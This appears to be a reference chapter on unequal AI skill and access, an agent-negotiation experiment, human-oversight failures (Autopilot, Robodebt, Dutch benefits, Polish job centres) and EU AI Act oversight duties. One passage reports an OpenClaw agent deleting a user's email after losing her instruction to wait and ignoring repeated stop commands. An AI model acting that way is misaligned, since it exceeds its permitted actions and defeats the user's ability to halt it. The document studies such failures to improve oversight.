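Use of a single company's product is similarly uneven. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a million conversations and other requests to the company's Claude models in February 2026. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total after adjusting for population, up from 45% three months earlier. Use became more even within the United States, where the ten leading states' share fell from 40% to 38%, but at the latest pace the states would still need five to nine years to reach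 roughly equal use.

### Who knows how to use and question AI

Researchers were studying unequal knowledge of algorithms before ChatGPT existed. *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (Cotter and Reisdorf, 2020) surveyed American internet users about how search engines choose and rank results. People with more education tended to know more, and so did people who used search engines more often and for more purposes. The paper calls algorithms "experience technologies", meaning people come to understand them by using them.

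Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, surveyed 1,624 people in Norway, one of the world's most digitally connected countries. Even there, 61% reported little or no awareness of algorithms, and awareness was lower among older and less educated people. People rated their own awareness, so the survey couldn't show who was overrating their knowledge.

In December 2022, Pew asked American adults to identify the use of AI in six everyday settings, such as product recommendations and email spam filters. Only 30% got all six right, and people with more education did better.

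Since then, awareness has spread quickly but unevenly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 96% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI by February 2026. But 20% of people with lower incomes had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of those with upper incomes. Among people aged 65 and over, 30% had heard nothing about them.

People who have heard of chatbots don't necessarily understand them. In tests by Tully and colleagues and by the Rutgers researchers, people got only about half the answers right, and daily users in the Rutgers survey did no better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn about algorithms by using them. People may learn less from using chatbots than search engines because a search engine shows a ranked list, whereas a chatbot's answer reveals little about how the software produced it. The surveys also asked different people different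 questions, so the contrast may mean less than it seems to.

Confidence in using chatbots is also unequal, even among people who use them. Gottfried and colleagues give the shares of all adults who are extremely or very confident in using chatbots. Dividing these by the share of each group who use chatbots gives about 44% of male users and 32% of female users, and roughly 45% of users under 30 compared with about a quarter of those 65 and over. The less confident groups aren't necessarily worse at spotting mistakes, and they may check more.

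Few people seem to practise the skill of directing a chatbot. Users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30% of conversations, according to a report in Axios' *Finish Line* on Anthropic's AI Fluency Index. Typing an instruction such as "tell me when you're unsure" takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows that a chatbot may sound sure when it shouldn't would think to do it.

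Experience is associated with better results. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about five percentage points more often. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about four when it also controlled for the model, the country and the purpose. The longer-standing users also handed over whole tasks less often and refined their work with Claude more.

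Anthropic acknowledges that learning may not explain this. People who got poor results may have given up within six months, and the earliest users may have been more skilled from the start. In poorer countries, the few people who use Claude are often technical specialists, so the average user can look skilled while most of the population has no experience at all. If practice is the cause, however, early users will keep their lead over people who start two years later with the same tool, much as the knowledge gap hypothesis predicts for news.

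### Who gets the better system

Experts and ordinary users may not have the same tool. Axios reports that free versions of chatbots are often less reliable than paid ones, and cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, who says that companies don't build the free models for accuracy. OpenAI's cheapest plan with an always-on agent costs $20 a month, which is much harder for a typical family to afford in Nairobi than in San Francisco.

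Paying doesn't guarantee the best model either, because the user may have to choose it. In February 2026, paying Claude users could pick Opus, then Anthropic's strongest type of model, but the default was the weaker Sonnet. They used Opus for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Mollick thinks most people who post examples of AI doing something stupid are using a free model or haven't selected a smarter one. A subscriber who doesn't know that the better model exists, or how to select it, pays the same price for the weaker one.

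People also use stronger models more often for better-paid kinds of work. For every extra $10 an hour that a task would earn in the American labour market, the share of Claude conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points. In a later edition of the same series, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in its chatbot and its tool for office work. These figures describe tasks, not users' incomes. Some of the pattern is sensible, since simple tasks such as suggesting a recipe don't need the strongest model. Anthropic ran an experiment on its own staff to find out whether a weaker model puts its users at a disadvantage.

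### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office, in which AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings. The 69 volunteers each had $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they would accept and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack. Nobody could step in, and the agents never asked the volunteers for approval.

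The company ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one was real. Only one was, a run in which everyone had Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods. The comparison between models therefore comes largely from simulated sales, though of things people owned and wanted to sell.

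| | Difference when the person had Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher, which could be due to chance |

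The seller's advantage was roughly 13% of the average price of about $20. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer's agent paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 for the same bike when Opus was. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku as the seller and $65 with Opus, partly because Haiku's opening price was lower.

Telling an agent to negotiate hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Users could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions, at least in this market. Anthropic notes, however, that Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform.

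People with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic asked the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other to rank their results from the two runs. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku.

Saying people "didn't notice" slightly overstates the evidence. Seventeen of 28 people preferred Opus, and in such a small group, at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. A difference of a few dollars on a second-hand item is also easy to overlook, and people might check the price of a car more carefully.

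The results have other limitations. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. The agents may also have differed in which deals they pursued, which could exaggerate the effect on prices. Both models came from the same company, which earns more when customers choose the stronger one. The experiment can't show whether the gap would stay at a few dollars in a larger market, grow with the price, or shrink if people could step in. Still, Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared prices for the same goods, so differences between the people or their belongings are unlikely to explain the gap.

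### Why overriding can't recover an unnoticed loss

One of the agents in the real market bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anyone would spot that mistake, and an approval prompt would probably have prevented it. But a prompt asking the bike's seller whether to accept $38 would have described the offer accurately, and a seller whose minimum was lower would have had no reason to decline. The only problem with the offer was that a better agent would have got $65, which the prompt could not have shown.

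People override an output when something makes them doubt it. If they can't tell a good deal from a poor one, they will reject both at the same rate, which by the earlier formula usually does more harm than good. Their own negotiating skill makes no difference if they never find out that they need to use it.

Project Deal's participants had more information than an ordinary customer would, because they saw the results of all four runs side by side before ranking them. Someone who sells a bike through an agent sees only the price that agent got and has no second market to compare it with.

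People can detect the loss only by comparing many deals, as Anthropic did. A company could do this with its own records, and a regulator or consumer group could send different agents to buy and sell the same goods. Publishing the results would let people choose a better agent beforehand, as the accuracy scores did in Erlei and colleagues' artificial market. But a company that charges more for its stronger model would mainly be advertising that model, which wouldn't help people who can't afford it.

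Upgrades would also partly cancel out. A seller's extra $2.68 comes from the buyer, so if everybody had the stronger model, nobody would have this advantage, though everyone might still gain if better agents found more deals worth making. Most of the errors in the experiments on AI advice do not depend on what other people use. A symptom checker that misses a warning sign is wrong regardless, whereas a competent negotiating agent can still lose to a better one.

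### Whether AI narrows gaps or widens them

Giving everyone the same system would not necessarily bring their results closer together. Two well-known field studies, each of which gave its participants the same AI help, found opposite effects on the weaker performers.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, newer and less skilled agents improved substantially, while the most skilled or experienced gained little. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message over WhatsApp for five months, and gave a control group a standard business guide.

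| | Support agents | Kenyan entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5,179 | 640 |
| How they came to have AI | The employer introduced it group by group | The researchers assigned it at random |
| Average result | 14% more productive | No clear change in business performance |
| Weaker performers | Gained the most | Did about 8% worse |
| Stronger performers | Gained little | Did about 15% better |

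The 14% comes from the 2023 version of the support study, as reported in *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024).

The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Support agents answer similar questions all day, and some already do it very well. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that less skilled agents had begun to write more like the skilled ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on what the best agents did. There is no such model answer for a shopkeeper in Nairobi deciding whether to cut prices or stock something new, because the right choice depends on the street, the customers and the competition. The AI has only the details that the owner thinks to mention.

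The entrepreneurs also had to choose what to ask and which advice to accept. An early version of the paper linked the weaker owners' losses to the harder problems they brought to the adviser. The weaker owners may also have been worse at telling which suggestions suited their business. That would fit the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which people who were good at a task seemed better at judging when to trust the AI. A support agent who picks a bad reply usually hears from the customer within minutes, but an owner who takes bad advice may not see the effect until the end of the month, and even then may blame something else.

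Ordinary users are in both positions at different times. Many people have written good complaints to airlines, and someone who asks a chatbot how to word one will probably benefit most if they write badly. Someone asking whether to leave a job or how to invest their savings is in a position closer to that of the Kenyan owners. They also have no employer to choose the tool for them and monitor how it performs.

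Newer studies complicate the hopeful result from customer support. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work. The gap between workers can therefore narrow partly because the best get worse, which doesn't help customers. Similarly, a smaller gap between AI users would not be a sign of success if it came from skilled users checking the AI's output less.

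*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) tested whether skill in working with AI, which it calls "AI Interaction Competence", determines who benefits from it. This skill includes stating a goal clearly, judging answers that may be wrong, and refining a request in steps. It is close to what this reference calls AI fluency. In a controlled experiment in education, differences in this skill affected how much people gained from AI. Some training and a framework for thinking about the task brought results closer together without lowering the average.

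This outcome is better than that of the Boston Consulting Group experiment, where training in writing prompts seems to have backfired. The difference may be due to what each training taught or to the tasks. A university or an employer can put everyone through a course, but people who use AI at home have to find one themselves. Those who would gain most from it may be the least likely to know they need it.

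## Cases in which people could not stop or correct a system

Even people trained in AI can't always stop a system. Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend. In February 2026 she watched on her phone as an AI agent deleted her email, and she couldn't stop it.

Cases like this one show how oversight breaks down when the losses are real and nobody planned the failure. Like the incident reports that Wang and colleagues sorted, they can't show how often it breaks down. Some of the best-documented cases involve simple automation with little or no AI, but the people affected face much the same problem. In each case, somebody lacked at least one of the things that Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs: knowledge of what is happening, the power to change it, the time and attention to act, and the motive.

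### An inbox and a stop command

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a small computer at home and instructed by text message. She had come to trust it after it worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

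The real inbox was far bigger than the test one. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills this window, the software compresses the earlier material so that the agent can carry on, a step known as compaction. Yue's instruction to wait was part of the earlier material and, by her account, did not survive. Only that sentence in the conversation had kept the agent from deleting email, which it had the technical means to do.

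Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to find all the remaining old mail and "nuke it". Yue ran to the computer and shut down the processes there. When she later asked the agent what had happened, it replied with an apology and agreed that she had a right to be upset, Tom's Hardware reports.

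Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Almost everything known about the sequence of events comes from Yue.

Two conditions failed in turn. Before 6:00 she lacked knowledge, since she had no sign that her instruction was gone. Once she saw the deletions, she knew enough, was paying attention and badly wanted to stop them, but she had no power to do so from her phone. Her stop commands were pseudo-options, which only seemed to give her control. The control that worked was in another room, and she kept losing email until she reached it.

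Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope there is for the rest of us if someone in her job can make it. The case suggests that teaching people about AI may not solve the problem. Yue could explain compaction afterwards, but knowing that it happens does not tell a user which sentence a program will drop, or when. A setting that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have protected both Yue and someone who had never heard of a context window.

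Her expertise did help at the end, because she knew which machine the agent was running on and how to shut it down. A less technical owner might have kept typing "stop". Someone whose agent runs on a company's servers can't shut down the machine and has to rely on the company's pause button.

One case also can't show that experts do no better than anyone else. People who work on AI try new agents early and give them more to do, so there are more chances for something to go wrong. Her post drew close to 10 million views largely because of her job, and the same loss of emails would probably not have made the news if it had happened to someone in another field.

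### Driver assistance

Far more people supervise an automated system when they drive. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Supervising the system is a different job from driving, and drivers get no special training for it.

Many drivers misunderstand how closely they must supervise a car that partly drives itself. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five partially automated driving systems, giving only their names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Experience doesn't reliably correct the mistake. When the institute surveyed regular users in 2022, 42% of those with Autopilot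 and 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Super Cruise does allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but they must still watch the road.

Companies have encouraged the confusion. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial in which Tesla used staged footage and told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

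Drivers also need time to take over from an automated car. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers about 75 metres in that time. The averages in individual situations ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Steering steadily again takes longer, about 35 to 40 seconds in a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues. Most of these experiments gave drivers a signal to take over, but a driver using Autopilot may get no signal and have to notice the danger first.

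Even so, lack of time was not the main problem in the crashes that regulators examined. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of 956 crashes of Teslas with Autopilot. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Most drivers in the crashes NHTSA analysed braked or steered too late or not at all. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and judged that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving the system did.

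Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time. These drivers had a brake pedal and every reason to use it, but they weren't paying attention, and many of them probably didn't know how closely they needed to. Bainbridge's operators had the same trouble staying attentive, but they at least knew that watching was their job.

NHTSA also counted 111 crashes in which a car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering. Overriding a system normally requires a decision, but drivers who have full power to override automatic steering can do so unknowingly with a slight pull on the wheel. In a later case, the driver of a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot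 In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update had worked. The agency also opened an inquiry into how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. By the summer of 2026, that inquiry had reached the last stage before a forced recall. It covers 3.2 million vehicles, Electrek reports.

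### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake.

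Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs were blaming the car although the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. Tesla also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer replied that the name "Autopilot" misled people, because the system only assists a driver.

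On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found both sides at fault and assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report of Electrek's coverage. The law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

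The award may not last, because Tesla appealed after Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026. Bloom said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. On July 9 several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. A coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August.

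The jury's percentages reflect its judgement about fault and don't measure what caused the crash. But the split is reasonable, because the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, and the company could have made it harder for him to stop watching.

### Robodebt

McGee had a steering wheel, but people assessed by a government system usually have no controls. They can correct it only by persuading someone else that it is wrong.

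From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process known as Robodebt to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software, which needed no AI, spread a person's annual pay from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay money.

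Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual pay was $13,000. If the tax record showed the job as lasting all year, the software would assign her $500 in each of the 26 fortnights. She would appear to have failed to report $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and the software would calculate a debt she did not owe, even though her annual total was correct.

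Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, examined the scheme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against Australia's government. The scheme's first letters to people did not give the number of the helpline for these debts or explain that the department might average their income. The letters asked people to "confirm" their income information. Someone who truthfully confirmed the correct annual figure could create a debt by doing so.

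Contesting the debt was possible but confusing. One complainant, Ms D, had her payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but couldn't work out how to enter fortnightly earnings in the online system. She asked for a reassessment and, by her account, received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that the decision stood. The debt fell only after she took her payslips to an office and asked for another review, in which a specialist did the calculation by hand.

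The hardest part for claimants was proving what they had earned. The department asked about pay from as far back as 2010, but the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, and some employers had closed. The department had legal powers to get the records from employers and had used them under the old manual process, but under the new process it left this to claimants. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes this as reversing the burden of proof.

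Glenn's case studies show how much a human review could change:

| Complainant | First debt | After review | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | She could not find where to enter her fortnightly pay |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | He accepted the annual figure because it was correct |
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | The tax record showed a job lasting all year that she said she had left in November |
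| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | The letters went to an online account that she had set up only for health insurance |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address while she was abroad |

Together, these reviews cut the total debt by about 93%. Glenn chose the cases to illustrate problems, so the figure does not represent debts in general. The department could not have supplied a general figure because it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

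The old process had limited the harm because it was slow. Staff had investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. The department expected the new system to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, which was possible only because claimants now did most of the checking. By the end, it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and had collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). One claimant told a Senate inquiry that staff had insisted on the phone that the claimant's circumstances had changed when they hadn't, and asked, "How do you fight that?" (testimony reproduced in barnoldlaw, *Robodebt*, 2022).

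The claimants had a strong motive to correct the system, but they did not know how it worked and often could not prove it wrong. Officials had the knowledge and the means to do so, but some lacked the motive. Lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The Ombudsman's office had access to far more information than any claimant, yet it concluded in 2017 that the scheme followed the law and that its debts were accurate given the information the department had.

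Part of the explanation emerged nine years later, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for the cabinet in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities but judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute. It cleared the four other people it investigated.

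Robodebt continued until late 2019, when the government's own senior lawyer advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful and the Federal Court ruled against it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, explanations in plain language, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them.

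### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority ruined families even though it kept officials involved at almost every step. Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and must later show that they were entitled to it. For years the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance over small failures, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Bills could run to tens of thousands of euros.

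From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones for risk. Applications with high scores went to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why a score was high. The official therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the model. Parents could not see that they had a score at all. The model also took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

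Parents who tried to contest a decision often could not find out what they had done wrong. Some asked for their files and received pages of blacked-out text. Even parents who knew what the problem was could not always fix it. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who found the missing receipt for a few hundred euros, or admitted the shortfall and offered to pay it, could still owe the full year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

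In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

The model accounts for only part of the scandal, which has become a standard warning about AI. The model helped choose whom to check, but people chose the harsh penalties. Fraud teams also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, without using a model to select them. A better model would have sent fewer innocent parents for checking, but it would not have helped those who had made a small mistake.

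### Clerks who could change the computer's category

Unlike these two governments, Poland recorded how often officials disagreed with the software. In 2014 its job centres began sorting unemployed people into three categories with a points system based on 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a clerk entered the rest after an interview. The category determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people fell into the lowest category, which in practice offered most of them no help.

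Clerks could change the category if they thought it was wrong, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Since 49.3% of clerks had changed a category at least once, not knowing how hardly explains the low rate.

Clerks had to type a justification to change the computer's category but not to accept it, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered every change. They also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* likewise attributes the low number of changes to lack of time and to clerks' fear of trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

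The 0.58% is hard to interpret, though, because nobody knows how many of the categories were wrong and should have been changed. Clerks also had a less visible way to influence the result. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them, so one clerk recorded "too much competition" when employers were turning a person away for having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score. A clerk who adjusts the answers until the category seems right has overruled the computer, but the statistics don't include the decision and nobody can review it.

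The unemployed people could not review it either, and they had no way to appeal. Ministry guidance told clerks to hide the questionnaire and its possible answers, in case people tried to cheat. Some of those interviewed did not realise they were being sorted, and one had never heard of the categories.

A study of the same system, *How context matters* (2025), groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. Earlier research focused mainly on the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. Even without such bias, a clerk with five minutes, a long queue and a watchful supervisor might accept the computer's category.

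The system was corrected from outside the job centres. Campaigners went to court to get the questions and scoring rules published. State auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80% of job centres wanted it changed. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled against it on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it could use. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

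### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

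One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions they had rarely practised. Automation had helped create the situation in which the crew made their errors.

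The idea involves two claims that need checking in each case, that the person had little control and that they got more than their share of the blame. McGee's case fits only partly. He had more immediate control over the car than anyone else, and an attentive driver could have braked. If Tesla had persuaded the jury that his admission of fault settled the matter, he would have taken the company's share of the blame as well as his own. Yue's case is more unusual because she volunteered for the blame. She chose to give the agent access to her real inbox, but she did not design the program, which could lose an instruction to wait.

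Robodebt's claimants were not operating anything, so they fall outside Elish's original idea, but they were similarly accused because of an error made by the department's software.

Organisations can also blame an algorithm when there is no convenient person to blame. Kate Crawford, a researcher whom Ahmed quotes, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies say the algorithm did it.

A nominal supervisor can be useful to an organisation even before anything goes wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, warns that if people can't oversee an algorithm as intended, requiring them to do so may reduce scrutiny of it without fixing the problem. Officials can point to the clerk who makes the final decision, even if that clerk has only five minutes to make it.

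Fear of blame also affects how people oversee a system. A Polish clerk who changed a category was personally responsible for the decision and would have to defend it if it turned out badly, whereas one who accepted a bad category could say that the computer had chosen it. When an organisation records and questions only overrides, it is safest for staff to agree with the system.

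## Legal rights to human oversight and human review

Unemployed people in Poland could not appeal against the category a computer gave them, and the clerks who could change it rarely did. European law now tries to deal with both problems. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires organisations to put competent people in charge of certain AI systems, but its main duties on human oversight do not yet apply as of December 2026. Data protection law lets people contest some decisions that computers make about them.

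### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which are mainly those that help with decisions in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and those that keep a product safe. The list includes systems that set prices for life and health insurance, but not those that set prices for car insurance.

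Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official edition of the current text, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
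- stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The stop commands that Summer Yue typed to her email agent would have failed the last requirement, had it applied. The list does less to keep overseers attentive. It requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but general warnings about AI's mistakes had little effect in experiments. Article 14 also doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

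Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the text). Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform people when AI helps to make a decision about them, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft for giving little emphasis to overseers' responsibilities. The final Act improves on this, but it doesn't define competence or set a minimum time for each decision. A Polish clerk who has five minutes per person would have to argue that the required "support" includes enough time.

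Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to systems at every level of risk. It covers an organisation's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, but not its customers or the people it makes decisions about.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system from one of the listed areas, other than critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if an official made the final decision, so it would cover someone like the Dutch parents whose risk scores led to a manual check, if the check ended in a decision against them.

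### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 but did not change their wording or that of Article 86. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies needed to assess AI systems.

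| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | Has applied since February 2025, and in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Has applied since August 2, 2026 |
| Design high-risk systems for human oversight (Article 14) | Starts on December 2, 2027 for the listed areas, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
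| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Starts on the same two dates |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Has applied since August 2, 2026, but possibly not to any system yet |

Ordinary users are most likely to notice the duty in the second row. It covers any system that interacts directly with people, such as a chatbot, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Knowing that a chatbot is AI doesn't help anyone judge whether its answers are right.

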